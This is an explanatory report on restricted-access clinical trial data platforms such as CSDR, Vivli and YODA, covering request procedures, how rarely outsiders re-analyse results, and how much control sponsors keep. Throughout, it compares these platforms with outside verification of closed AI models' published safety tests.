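# Restricted-access clinical trial data platforms as a precedent for verifying research on closed AI models

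## How researchers get access to patient-level trial data

Clinical trial data platforms let outside researchers apply to use patient-level data, which is the record of each participant in a trial with identifying details removed. Most of the trials on the largest platforms come from drug companies, which began taking such applications in 2013. Before then, a researcher who doubted a published result usually had to write to the company or the trial's investigators and hope for an answer.

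The platforms address a problem that also arises outside medicine. Outsiders can check a company's findings about its own product only with material that the company controls. A drug company that announces that its drug prevents strokes also holds the records that would show whether it counted the strokes correctly. The developer of a closed AI model, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) stay inside the company, is in much the same position when it publishes the results of its own safety tests. Regulators can often demand the evidence. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a company seeks approval for a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely obtains the patient-level data and repeats the analyses. Other scientists cannot demand the data and have to request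 it.

### What a trial produces

In a randomised trial, participants are randomly assigned to get either the treatment being tested or something else for comparison, often a placebo. For example, a company might give a new migraine drug to 400 people and a placebo to 400 others, then count how many in each group have their migraine days fall by at least half within twelve weeks.

Before the first patient enrols, the company sponsoring the trial writes a protocol. It sets out who may join, what dose they take, and which outcomes the staff will measure and when. The sponsor's statisticians add an analysis plan, which fixes the calculations before anyone knows the results, including how to handle patients who drop out. A reader can compare these two documents with the published article to see whether the sponsor changed the planned outcomes or analysis after seeing the results. Burgwinkel and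 colleagues cite a prominent article that reported less major bleeding with the painkiller celecoxib than with similar drugs, based on six-month outcomes. The protocol had specified one year, and regulators who analysed the one-year outcomes did not confirm the benefit.

During the trial, clinic staff fill in a case report form for each participant. The entries go into a raw dataset, which programmers convert into an analysis-ready one. In the migraine trial, they would turn each patient's twelve weeks of diary entries into a single yes or no. With both datasets and the analysis plan, an outsider can find mistakes in that conversion and in the statistics that follow. Such mistakes can reverse a trial's result. A trial published in 2018 reported that a self-management programme helped people with chronic lung disease. Ten months later its authors retracted the article because, during a secondary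 analysis, they had found that a coding error had swapped the two groups and that the programme had done harm.

Outside researchers find it much harder to detect mistakes made earlier, such as copying a patient's details wrongly or filing a symptom under the wrong heading. These would show up only in the completed forms and the clinic's own notes, but the "annotated case report form" that sponsors typically supply is a blank form with labels, as GSK's *Sponsor Specific Details* page on one of the platforms explains.

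After the trial, the sponsor writes a clinical study report for regulators. The report's appendices include the protocol, the blank form for recording each patient's data and the analysis plan, according to *Clinical Trial Data Sharing Ecosystem*, a paper from EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade federation. The journal article that doctors read contains only a short selection of this material. In *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*, study reports gave complete information on 86% of the outcomes that matter to patients, compared with 39% for journal articles and public trial registers combined. Study reports also make design flaws easier to spot. In *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone for treatment of patients*, which covered trials of two antipsychotic drugs, 80% of study reports described how staff had concealed the next patient's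 group assignment, a basic safeguard against bias, compared with 33% of journal articles.

A study report is still the sponsor's own account. In trials of human papillomavirus vaccines, the comparison injections often contained active substances such as aluminium compounds. *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines* found that 17 of the journal articles and 14 of the 24 study reports labelled these injections "placebo".

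### Why sponsors restrict access

Sponsors have a legal duty to protect participants' identities, and deleting names is not enough to meet it. EFPIA cites research suggesting that a birth date, a gender and a five-digit postal code are enough to identify up to 87% of the US population. Any dataset detailed enough to be useful carries some risk of re-identification. A sponsor that publishes documents openly has to assume that someone will try to identify the patients, so it redacts heavily. It can leave more in if it knows who the users are and binds them by contract. EFPIA has an interest in controlled access, but the trade-off between openness and detail is real. It partly benefits whoever is checking the research, because controlled access gives them better data than open publication would.

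Sponsors may also withhold data for commercial reasons. Trial documents can contain trade secrets, and a rival could use the data to help its own product. *Sponsor Specific Details* lists "an actual or potential competitive risk" among GSK's grounds for withholding data, along with commercial use and conflicts of interest.

Companies also feared that sharing data would lead to bad science. In 2013 a representative of PhRMA, the American industry's trade group, told Pharmacy Times that government release of raw data without context "could potentially jeopardize public health in the long run" (*Pharmaceutical Trade Groups Endorse Data Sharing with Conditions*). This is the most awkward of the industry's reasons, because it can justify screening people who want to check a claim before they have checked anything. Early experience gave it little support. Joseph Ross, a founder of Yale's platform,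 said at a 2019 workshop that its users had published no spurious safety findings that disrupted patient care (National Academies, *Data-Sharing Platforms*, 2020). But Ross was describing his own project, which had produced 26 published papers by then, and all its users had passed a review, so its record cannot show what unscreened access would have led to.

### How the platforms arose

Yale University was the first to act, starting the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project in 2011 with one company, Medtronic, and one product, a protein that surgeons use to make bone grow in spinal operations (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018, *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*). Yale commissioned two independent analyses of the patient-level data from all the product's trials. Once both teams had published, in June 2013, other researchers could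 apply for the same data.

In October 2012 the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) announced a plan for a system through which researchers could request patient-level trial data. The system opened in May 2013 and was the first of its kind online from a drug company. A panel of outside experts was to judge the proposals, and GSK described the portal as its first step towards an independent custodian for data from many organisations. In January 2014 a shared site, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), replaced the portal, and Roche and Boehringer Ingelheim also joined it early on. GSK moved its data to the new site and counted more than 450 of its studies there (GSK, 2014).

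Meanwhile, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, proposed in 2013 to release trial data with fewer limits on who could see them. RAPS's *PhRMA, EFPIA Call for Clinical Data Transparency* reported that the trade groups EFPIA and PhRMA opposed the plan, and that leaked documents showed they intended to lobby patient groups against it. That same week, on 24 July 2013, the two groups issued joint principles. Member companies committed to share patient-level data, on request, with qualified researchers doing legitimate research on medicines approved in the United States and the European Union. PhRMA's *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing* exempted companies from sharing data wherever someone could plausibly re-identify patients. The commitment took effect on 1 January 2014 and remains voluntary.

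The EMA started publishing clinical reports in 2016. It stopped in December 2018 because of Brexit and planned to resume gradually from September 2023, according to *A landscape analysis for responsible transparency and clinical data disclosure* (Stolk and Huiskes-Berends, 2024), which the two trade groups commissioned. The reports do not include the full patient-level datasets, so anyone who wants to redo the calculations still depends on the sponsors' voluntary scheme.

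Under a 2014 agreement with Johnson & Johnson, Yale's YODA Project handles requests for data from the company's trials and makes the final decision on each one, while the company pays for the work. The data became available in October 2014. Vivli, a nonprofit funded largely by its members' fees, opened another multi-sponsor platform in July 2018.

By 2020, the way to request trial data depended on the company. Ventresca, Schünemann and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis*, looked at companies that had publicly certified that they followed the 2013 principles. They counted 26 that used at least one online portal. Of these, 12 used CSDR, 11 used Vivli, and some ran their own portals. The other companies took requests by email. Companies have since moved towards Vivli. GSK has sent all new requests there since 2023, and AstraZeneca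 has closed its own portal to outside applicants and refers them to Vivli. Open Pharma (2026) noted in January that Novartis, a long-standing CSDR member, had joined Vivli too.

### One request from proposal to publication

Suppose a university team wants to check the migraine result and finds the trial listed on CSDR. The team first writes a proposal. *Opening clinical trial data*, an account by early users, lists the required parts: a summary for lay readers, the study design, the outcomes of interest, a statistical analysis plan and a publication plan. The team also names its members, funders and any conflicts of interest.

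An administrative check comes next. On CSDR, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, confirms that the form is complete, that the team includes a qualified statistician and that the team intends to publish. Vivli also requires a statistician, but YODA does not.

The proposal then goes to the sponsor. According to CSDR's help page *Review of Requests*, sponsors generally check whether the patients' consent covers the new research, whether the data exist and can support the analysis, and whether the proposal competes with the sponsor's own publication plan. A sponsor can decline the request before any outside expert has seen it, but has to give a reason, which CSDR publishes. At YODA, the company's check is narrower. Company staff do not learn who made the request, and they report on whether the data are available and whether similar work is under way.

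If the sponsor agrees, CSDR's review panel assesses the scientific rationale, the methods, the publication plan, conflicts of interest and the team's qualifications. Applicants can expect a decision about 90 days after they submit, and they cannot appeal it. Vivli's process is similar, but some of its members skip a stage or use their own panel.

An approved team gets no data until its university signs a contract. CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement* forbids attempts to identify patients, requires the team to tell the sponsor and regulators of any safety concern immediately, and requires publication in a scientific journal within a year of finishing the analysis. Scott Shaunessy, CSDR's chair, told the 2019 workshop that the agreement had been "the single biggest obstacle" to faster access, and Ross said that negotiations at YODA often took three months or more, according to the National Academies.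 Vivli now says its contract is non-negotiable. CSDR's average time from submission to data access fell from 200 days in 2018 to 139 in 2019, according to *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020). YODA currently aims to decide within 30 days and to deliver the data within 30 days of receiving the signed contract, according to the Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* (2026).

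The team then logs in to a secure environment, a remote system where it can run its programs but cannot copy out patient records. According to CSDR's help page *Access to Data*, researchers get twelve months of access, which sponsors may extend, and sponsors cannot enter the team's work area unless the team asks for help. This restriction helps keep the analysis independent because the sponsor cannot watch it develop.

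YODA's early users told Ross and colleagues that the secure system's software was hard to learn and sometimes shut down and lost their work. They also had trouble importing data from other trials, which researchers must do to pool results from several companies. Some sponsors send files directly to researchers. Medtronic did so from the start, and YODA allows it for Johnson & Johnson trials when a team can show that the secure system won't meet its needs.

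YODA posts each approved proposal in full, so readers can compare what the analysts proposed with what they reported. If no journal article appears, it also posts a summary of the results. Users keep access for five years after a project ends so they can answer questions about their published work, but they must apply again for any new analysis.

### Four kinds of checking

Once the team has access, its work depends on its question. Suppose the migraine drug made many people feel sick, so 100 of the 400 who took it dropped out, compared with 20 of the 400 on placebo. As the analysis plan required, the statisticians counted only those who finished. Of the 300 who finished on the drug, 150 (50%) improved, compared with 152 of the 380 (40%) who finished on placebo. The company reports a benefit of ten percentage points.

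A reproduction repeats this calculation on the same data by the same method. If the team also gets 50% and 40%, it has confirmed the company's arithmetic but has not tested whether the company chose the right calculation.

A re-analysis by another method might count everyone who dropped out as not having improved, on the grounds that a drug doesn't help people who stop taking it. The improvement rates would then be 150 of 400 (37.5%) on the drug and 152 of 400 (38%) on placebo. The benefit disappears, though nobody made an arithmetical error. The two sides disagree about how to treat missing patients, and the data alone will not settle which is right.

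Secondary analysis means any new use of existing trial data. It includes both of these, but in most secondary analyses researchers study a question the trial was not designed to answer, such as whether the drug works less well in older people. These analyses can be valuable without testing the company's claim.

Replicating a trial means recruiting new patients and running it again, which takes years and a great deal of money. A replication can expose a result that arose by chance or from badly recorded data, and reanalyzing the original dataset can't reliably do either. But if the new result differs, the reason may be a different mix of patients rather than a fault in the first trial.

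These words have no settled meanings, as Burgwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, and researchers often say "replication" when they mean reproduction. GSK does this on its CSDR page, where it warns that anonymisation may prevent researchers from "fully replicating" its results. The company blanks exact ages above 89, shifts all of a patient's dates by up to a year in either direction, and deletes free text. If a team gets 49% where the company published 50%, it may therefore have found an error, or anonymisation may have caused the difference.

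Reproducing a trial's results takes work even when the investigators are willing to share their data. Burgwinkel and colleagues obtained the data from a German trial of rectal cancer treatment from the original investigators, not through a platform, and gave it to five teams of doctoral students. The dataset had no guide to its variables, some of which were in German, so the organisers had to write one. Most teams reproduced the main finding, which was about how long patients survived without the disease returning.

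For a closed model, the closest equivalent to patient-level data is a log of every test question and the model's answer. An outsider with that log and the developer's scoring rules could reproduce a published score. Scoring the same answers by a different rule, such as counting refusals as failures, would be a re-analysis by another method. Searching the log for a behaviour the developer had not tested for would be a secondary analysis. A replication would put new questions to the same version of the model, which is possible only while the developer keeps that version available.

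## What platform records show about who asks for data and why

By 1 October 2026, researchers had sent Vivli 2,233 requests for data, and the platform listed 8,711 studies from 59 contributors. Vivli (2026) reports 1,054 approvals and 281 denials. Researchers had withdrawn another 865 requests, and 228 were in progress.

The totals support only a rough estimate of the approval rate, from about half to about four-fifths. Of the requests that were either approved or refused, 79% were approved. That figure may be too high, because some researchers may withdraw after a sponsor raises objections, and the totals don't separate them from researchers who lost interest. If every withdrawal were counted as a refusal, the rate would be 48%. Dividing approvals by all requests gives 47%, but this treats both withdrawn and unfinished requests as failures. The estimate is also rough because the categories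 overlap, adding up to 195 more than the number of requests.

YODA's published totals leave out refusals, so they don show how many requests the project received. Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025), an interview with Joseph Ross and a Johnson & Johnson manager, reports that YODA had approved 431 proposals by 1 January 2025, which had led to 157 publications. Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* (2024) had reported 433 approvals and 154 publications about two months earlier. The number of approvals should not have fallen, so at least one of those counts is slightly off.

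Many approved projects never produce a paper. Ross told Clinical Leader that many early users treated the data as an "extra" project and often failed to finish. YODA now requires researchers to report their results and checks every year whether they are still working on their projects. CSDR received 473 proposals between 2014 and January 2019, according to *Status, use and impact of sharing individual participant data from clinical trials*, a 2021 review of 93 studies by Ohmann, Moher and colleagues. Of these, 364 passed the initial checks, the review panel approved 291, and 222 teams got data. Ninety teams had finished their analyses by January 2018, and 41 of them had published at least one paper.

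*Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* cites earlier estimates that 18.6% of requests to CSDR, 16.8% of those to YODA and 6.5% of those to Vivli led to a publication. The figure for Vivli, the youngest of the three platforms, is out of date. Vivli now lists 646 publications, or 29 for every 100 requests, although one request can produce several papers.

### How few requests aim to check a result

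Ann Marie Navar and colleagues at Duke University made an early count of what researchers wanted the data for on CSDR, YODA and SOAR, a platform that later became part of Vivli. By the end of 2015, the platforms offered data from 3,255 trials and had received 234 proposals, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016). Researchers had asked for only 505 of the trials, or 15.5%. Of the 113 projects with signed agreements, just over half came from the United States.

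Navar's team classified each of these 113 projects by the main aim in its analysis plan. Fifty were secondary analyses of the treatment's effect, for instance in a subgroup of patients. Another 31 were studies of the disease itself or of what predicts response to treatment. Only five (4.4%) were meant to validate the trial's main result. Navar, who had expected more, said in an interview for *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases* (Proffitt, 2016) that "validation studies just haven't been done."

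Publications from the next few years give no sign that re-analyses became more common as researchers learned to use the platforms, which were still young in 2015. Ohmann and colleagues found 88 papers based on data from CSDR and YODA by mid-2019. Of these, 49 were secondary analyses, 30 were meta-analyses (which pool several trials), six were about research methods, and three were re-analyses. Vivli was still new and had produced very little.

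An overlapping team extended the search to December 2019 in *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use* (Anthony, Pellen and colleagues, 2021). They found 89 papers, again with three re-analyses and none from Vivli. The two searches drew on largely the same papers, so the second is more a check on the first count than new evidence.

Expected resistance from companies may discourage researchers from checking company trials, but it can't be the whole explanation, because requests to check results are also rare at a repository where no company is involved. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute runs this repository for trials that it funded itself. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite a review of 172 requests to the repository between 2000 and 2016, of which two were for reproduction. Heavier use of a repository doesn't necessarily bring more checking, since researchers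 had requested 88 of its 100 trials at least once, according to Ohmann and colleagues, a far higher share than on the company platforms.

All of these counts depend on what qualifies as a re-analysis. One of the heart institute's trials, TOPCAT, tested the drug spironolactone in a type of heart failure and found no benefit on its main outcome. *Clinical trial data sharing* (Rowhani-Farid, Grewal and colleagues, 2023) identified 23 papers that outside teams had published from the TOPCAT data and classified 15 of them as re-analyses of the primary outcome. That is a much larger share than two requests in 172, but many of the TOPCAT papers added variables, as a team would to find out whether the drug helped some kinds of patient more than others. Under a stricter classification, many of these papers would be secondary analyses.

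Classifying projects only by their main aim can also miss some attempts to check earlier studies. By June 2017, 17 YODA proposals had listed validation of an earlier study among their purposes, according to Ohmann and colleagues. That is about a quarter of either the 73 proposals received or the 65 approved. Two years later, YODA's data had led to 26 papers, one of them a re-analysis. Some teams may have reproduced the original result while studying another question and published only the answer to that question. Others may have given up. If successful reproductions go unreported, outsiders have confirmed more trials than the publications suggest, but readers can't tell which ones.

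Later counts don't show how common re-analyses have become, because they don't count them separately. Vivli's metrics page gives only a total for publications. Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues, in *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials*, looked at 294 Johnson & Johnson trials on YODA and found 1,699 further papers based on their patient-level data. They sorted these into pooled analyses and secondary analyses, with no category for re-analyses. They also found that 69% of the papers had at least one of the trial's original investigators as an author. Johnson & Johnson partly funded the study and employed several of its authors. But the 69% figure doesn't make YODA look good, since it means that most of the further research came from people who didn't need the platform to get the data.

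### Why researchers seldom check

Researchers get little credit for confirming what a journal has already published. Burgwinkel and colleagues note that people who re-analyse a trial often face doubts about whether a confirmation is worth publishing. Navar told Proffitt, "Scientists aren't as interested in repeating someone else's work." She wanted journals to commit to publishing re-analyses whatever the results, and warned that otherwise confirmations would go unpublished and the published record would be biased.

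The attention that re-analyses receive fits this account. Anthony and colleagues looked up each paper's Altmetric score, which combines mentions in the news, on social media and in policy documents. The median for papers based on shared data was 5.9. A re-analysis that contradicted a well-known trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents scored 1,407.5, more than five times the score of any other paper in the sample. A re-analysis that confirmed a trial of a heart catheter scored 46, also well above the median. These are only two papers, and online attention doesn't by itself advance a career. Still, a researcher who expects to confirm a trial's result has less reason to spend months on a re-analysis than one who expects to overturn it.

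Money is scarce too. Of the 113 projects in Navar's count, 77 (68%) had no direct funding, and she called for grants specifically for validation. But most of those unfunded teams were doing secondary analyses, so a lack of money alone can't explain why they chose new questions. It probably matters in combination with the lack of credit, because people working in their spare time tend to pick the project most likely to give them a paper.

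Re-analysis also takes a lot of work. The five student teams that Burgwinkel and colleagues assembled for the German rectal cancer trial spent several hundred hours in total, even though a doctor and a coordinator from the original study came to explain it. The students could reproduce some published subgroup results only after moving the boundary between two age groups by a year, because the article had described the groups wrongly. Another set of results never fully matched, and the teams later learned that the original analysis had included 19 records missing from the dataset they received. An outsider working alone in a secure environment could easily have mistaken either problem for their own mistake or an error in the trial's findings.

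Trial investigators' reluctance to share data for reanalysis may be another cause. In *Early Experiences With Journal Data Sharing Policies*, Tannenbaum, Ross and colleagues surveyed investigators who had published trials in three leading medical journals and received 90 replies. Of those who replied, 97% said they would share data for a meta-analysis a year after publication, but only 73% would do so for a repeat of the primary outcome analysis. The true gap may be wider, because at two of the three journals the survey went only to investigators who had already said they were willing to share.

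In the same survey, 78% of investigators said they would share data with an outsider who wanted to analyse a secondary outcome if they had no similar analysis planned themselves, but only 17% would if they did. These answers suggest that investigators worry more about losing a publication to a competitor than about having their work checked.

Reluctance matters most where investigators keep control of their data. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues compared 77 studies funded by the heart institute, which has a central repository, with 77 similar ones funded by the National Cancer Institute, which at the time let research groups decide whether to share. Outside teams obtained data from 20 of the heart studies and four of the cancer studies. They published 53 papers from the heart data and two from the cancer data. The two institutes also differed in other ways, and outsiders got no data from most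 of the studies in either group. Even if central repositories overcome some reluctance, they haven't made checking common, since only two of the 172 requests were for reproduction.

### Whether re-analysis is worth the effort

Some scientists think researchers are right to spend their time on work other than repeating analyses. The statisticians David Cox and Christl Donnelly worked on a large British field trial of whether culling badgers reduces tuberculosis in cattle. In a 2010 commentary that Burgwinkel and colleagues quote, they called the idea of requiring an independent repeat of statistical analyses before publication "not merely unnecessary but a misuse of relatively scarce expertise". They had released the trial's full data mainly so that others could ask new questions.

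The argument has some force, because few people can analyse a complex trial well, and an expert who spends a month confirming a sound result can't spend that month on a new one. The benefits of re-analysis are also hard to see. When Anthony and colleagues searched for policy documents that cited any of the 89 papers they studied, they found citations to only six. One was the paroxetine re-analysis, which the policy document used to argue for open data, not to give guidance on treating depression.

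The original team reported in *Nature* that widespread badger culling had both positive and negative effects on tuberculosis in cattle. In 2024 Paul Torgerson and colleagues re-analysed the data and reported no effects. Burgwinkel and colleagues treat this as a challenge to the view, shared by Cox and Donnelly, that such checks waste expertise.

The case is a weaker rebuttal than it looks because, as in the migraine example, a different answer doesn't establish that the first team was wrong. Cox and Donnelly also objected only to a general requirement to check analyses before publication, and one striking disagreement can't show that checking every trial would be worth the effort. That depends on how often a check finds an error that matters. But the case does count against complacency. The trial was prominent and Cox was one of the best-known statisticians of his time, so anyone rationing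 expert time might well have made checking this analysis one of their lowest priorities.

Routine checking would also be easier to defend if it needed less expert time. Burgwinkel and colleagues describe Reproducibility Copilot, an AI tool that reads a paper, its code and its supplementary files and rebuilds the analysis. In its developers' case study, it cut reproduction time from more than 30 hours to about one. Burgwinkel's team knew of no case in which AI had fully reproduced a published clinical trial, and any such tool would still need the data and a clear analysis plan. It could help with the arithmetic long before it could settle a dispute like the one over badgers, where experts disagree about the answer.

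Secondary analyses can also catch some errors. After the team behind the retracted lung disease trial found the swapped groups, two statisticians independently re-analysed the data and found a second, minor error in how the team had filled in missing values, according to Burgwinkel and colleagues. But the team had the advantage of knowing the data well and being able to trace the coding. An outsider who receives only the finished dataset may be unable to tell that the group labels are swapped.

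### Whether the possibility of a check deters error

Data access might improve trials even if hardly anyone uses it to check them. A statistician who knows that strangers may see the dataset has a reason to be more careful, and a company has a reason not to choose a flattering method after seeing the results. The National Academy of Medicine's *Individual Patient-Level Data Sharing for Continuous Learning* suggests that greater transparency "may enhance data integrity". Burgwinkel and colleagues similarly expect openness to scrutiny to encourage better reporting and documentation, but neither source offers data to support this.

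Little evidence seems to exist. Ohmann and colleagues searched for studies of the impact of research based on shared data and found two, both of which measured citations. To test whether promising access deters errors, someone would have to compare the errors in trials whose sponsors had promised access with those in similar trials whose sponsors had not. This would be difficult because finding the errors in the second group also requires access to the data.

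In their early years, the platforms probably did little to deter misreporting in an ordinary trial. Even if each of the five validation projects in Navar's count covered a different trial, outsiders had set out to check only about one in 650 of the available trials. Companies seeking approval for a drug in the United States already expected the FDA to repeat their analyses, so the platforms added little to their risk of exposure. The platforms could be a stronger deterrent for trials that regulators don't re-analyse, including many academic trials.

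An average also understates the risk of re-analysis for controversial trials, because critics choose which trials to examine. A disputed antidepressant trial is much more likely to be re-analyzed than a routine dosing study. Given how much attention the paroxetine paper received, even a small chance of a similar result might make a company careful.

But a company can also keep a trial off the platform. Ohmann and colleagues cite a study of 966 trials that had ended at least 18 months earlier, all from companies that each listed at least 100 studies on CSDR. Only 53% of the trials were on the site, and only 40% were there with all their datasets and documents. Delays and privacy rules may account for many of the gaps, but no one could use CSDR to check the missing trials.

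## Who decides on requests, and what they have refused

A researcher who finds a trial on a platform still needs approval to use the data. The platforms describe their reviewers as independent, but a panel can be independent of the sponsor in some respects and not others. To judge a platform, a reader needs to know who appoints the reviewers, who pays them, who sees a request first, who can veto it, who holds the data, and who can delay or shape what the researchers publish.

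### How much control sponsors keep

CSDR's review panel has a chair and three members, whose expertise covers statistics, running trials, ethics and the lay point of view. According to CSDR's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025), the panel is appointed independently of the companies, but the charter doesn't specify who chooses the members. A firm called Anaqua signs the members' contracts on behalf of the sponsors. Members receive a fee for each review, which sponsors must disclose. An independent consultant acts as the panel's secretariat, although the help page *Review of Requests* still lists the Wellcome Trust in that role.

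Sponsors get most of their control from being able to reject a proposal before the panel sees it. Some can also veto a proposal "in exceptional circumstances" if they see a potential conflict of interest or a competitive risk. They must use the veto before the panel starts its review, and CSDR publishes their justification. No sponsor can overturn the panel's decision.

Vivli's rules give sponsors more discretion. Under its *Independent Review Panel Charter*, the companies and institutions that contribute data choose whether to use the panel. The panel's secretariat and chair appoint its members, and Vivli pays them from contributors' fees. A contributor that uses the panel can't overturn its decisions, but any contributor may decline a request that doesn't meet its own sharing criteria.

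A sponsor that runs its own portal controls nearly every step. The BMJ reported in 2014 that three companies had set up their own "independent review panels", which could deny access. Outside experts on such a panel may judge proposals fairly, but they follow rules the company wrote. The developer of a closed AI model has similar control when it runs its own access programme for researchers.

| | CSDR | Vivli | YODA | Sponsor-run portal |
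|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | Not named; the charter describes the appointment as independent of sponsors | The panel's secretariat and chair, if the contributor uses the panel | Yale | The company |
| Who pays them? | Sponsors, per review | Contributors, through Vivli, per review | Partner companies, which fund the whole project | The company |
| Who sees a request first? | The secretariat, then the sponsor, then the panel | Vivli, then the contributor, then the panel if there is one | YODA; the company sees a version without names | The company |
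| Who can veto it? | The sponsor, before the panel's review; then the panel | The contributor, under its own criteria; then the panel if there is one | YODA, but the company decides whether it can supply unlisted trials | The company or its panel |
| Who holds the data? | The sponsor, until it releases them for an approved request | The contributor, until it releases them for an approved request | The company, until it releases them for an approved request | The company |
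| Who can delay or shape publication? | Sponsors can refuse proposals that compete with their own papers | Contributors can refuse proposals that compete with their own papers | The company receives the abstract but has no say over the paper | Depends on the company's contract |

### YODA's authority and its funding

YODA's arrangement with Johnson & Johnson gives the sponsor the least control of the four. "J&J transfers full authority to us," Ross said in Clinical Research News' *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project* (2017), and the company's chief medical officer said the same. Yale's reviewers judge each proposal without knowing who sent it or who is funding it. If they can't tell whether it has scientific merit, they consult experts with no ties to YODA or the company, according to the Yale School of Public Health.

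If Johnson & Johnson is already working on a similar analysis, YODA tells the applicants but does not treat the overlap as a reason to refuse them. Such overlap can be a reason for refusal at CSDR and Vivli.

The company pays for all this. Ross and colleagues reported in 2018 that industry partners had paid all of YODA's costs, and the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022) describes the funding as grants from participating companies. A gatekeeper that depends on one large funder has a reason to avoid offending it.

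YODA's early decisions show no sign that Johnson & Johnson's money bought protection from unwelcome research. By August 2018, YODA had received 100 requests for the company's data and rejected none, although it asked for changes to 36. These figures come from a paper that company employees helped write, but YODA also posts its reviews publicly, so outsiders can check the decisions. A request that threatened the sales of a major product would be a harder test, and the totals don't show whether YODA had received one.

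The company's remaining power is deciding which trials are available. When researchers want a trial that isn't already on the secure platform, Johnson & Johnson assesses whether it can legally and practically supply the data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research*, a case study based partly on interviews with both sides, therefore goes too far in concluding that the company "can't restrict sharing data with researchers for any reason". By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 unlisted trials, and 83 of them (40%) were unavailable. Most of the reasons were routine, such as a trial having ended less than 18 months earlier. In 11 cases a partner company had not agreed to share.

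Johnson & Johnson has little influence over what YODA's users publish. It has no right to comment on the substance of a paper, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The company waits 18 months after a study ends before sharing the data, so that its own investigators can publish first. A fixed delay applies to every applicant, so a company can't use it to single out a critic.

A company can also influence research less directly, by collaborating with the researchers who request its data. Two of the eight requests that researchers withdrew or YODA closed by August 2018 led to joint projects with Johnson & Johnson. Working together may have produced better research, but a team that works with the company is no longer an outside check on it.

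### Where requests to CSDR stopped

CSDR's *Metrics* lists the sponsors' decisions separately from those of the panel of outside experts. By April 2024, researchers had submitted 757 proposals. Sponsors turned down 24 during their checks and stopped two more over a conflict of interest or competitive risk. The panel approved 484 and rejected or advised resubmitting another 91. By these figures, the panel turned back more than three times as many proposals as the sponsors did.

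Formal refusals may understate how often sponsors block proposals. Another 134 proposals ended before they reached the panel because the researchers withdrew or stopped replying. CSDR's *Did Not Meet Requirements* explains that sponsors usually ask for more information before they refuse a proposal. As with Vivli's withdrawals, some of these researchers may have given up because they expected a refusal.

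The same page gives the sponsors' reasons for refusing. Ten of the proposals were not requests for patient-level data. Four competed with a sponsor's publication plan: two at Boehringer Ingelheim and one each at Novartis and Bayer. GSK turned down two because the applicants would not publish their AI models or code for broad non-commercial use.

Sponsors refused far more at an earlier stage, which the panel never sees. Researchers who want a trial that isn't listed on CSDR must first ask the sponsor whether it can be added. By September 2022 they had requested 1,791 such trials, and sponsors had refused 1,034 (58%). Novartis alone accounted for 298. A team that is refused can't submit a proposal for the trial, so the refusal doesn't count against CSDR's approval rate.

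Most of the published reasons are mundane. Roche refused access to 148 trials, 46 because it had finished the clinical study report less than 18 months before and 35 because they were phase I trials, the small early studies that its policy excludes (CSDR's *Reasons Access Not Provided Roche*). GSK refused access to 86, including 29 for which it had no data and 21 that it had no legal authority to share (CSDR's *Reasons why access cannot be provided (enquiries for GSK studies)*).

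GSK listed another 22 as "not accepted for publication". Waiting for a journal to accept the results protects the company's authors, and the wait may be short. But if no journal ever accepts them, outsiders can't get the data for the trials whose results are hardest to find elsewhere.

### What Vivli's refusal log contains

Vivli publishes a list of refusals that gives the sponsor, the number of trials, the project's title and a standard reason for each. The version dated 1 April 2026 contains 275 refusals by individual sponsors (Vivli). They concern about 240 requests, because a team that asks several companies for data can be refused by more than one. Six sponsors turned down request 10155, a project to speed up trials with data from health records. Five called its aim commercial or litigious, and the sixth, Biogen, said its trial hadn't collected the necessary data.

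| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Sponsor that gave it most often |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, contractual or consent terms prevent sharing | 74 | Roche (39) |
| Outside the sponsor's sharing policy | 40 | Pfizer (10) |
| Trial did not collect the data needed | 26 | Boehringer Ingelheim (7) |
| Competes with the sponsor's publication plan | 25 | Boehringer Ingelheim (10) |
| Data not appropriate for the proposal | 22 | AstraZeneca (6) |
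| Commercial or litigious aim | 19 | GSK (7) |
| Conflict of interest and competitive risk | 15 | AbbVie (6) |
| Sponsor lacks the legal authority to share | 15 | Pfizer (11) |
| Ongoing regulatory activities | 12 | AstraZeneca (4) |
| Risk of re-identifying a patient | 10 | AstraZeneca and Roche (3 each) |
| Other | 17 | Bristol Myers Squibb (5) |

The log also lists 78 cases in which a sponsor withheld particular trials from a request. The stated reason was competition or the sponsor's publication plan in only three of them.

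Legal limits are the most common reason for refusal, and many of them are probably genuine. A company can't share data that belong to a former partner, or use patients' records in ways that their consent forms rule out. Of the 74 refusals in the largest group, 67 have request numbers above 10,700, which suggests that they are recent. Vivli's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions new guidance from the US Department of Justice on sharing Americans' sensitive data in bulk with "Countries of Concern". This may explain some of the recent refusals, but the log doesn't give the applicants' countries.

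Sponsors cited their own publication plans or competitive risk in 40 of the 275 refusals (15%), affecting 39 of about 240 requests. Of all the refusals, these most clearly serve the sponsor's own interests, and their share varied sharply by company. They made up nine of AbbVie's 15 refusals and ten of Boehringer Ingelheim's 30, but only one of Pfizer's 40 and none of Roche's 48. The totals can't show which company is the most restrictive, because the log doesn't record how many requests each received.

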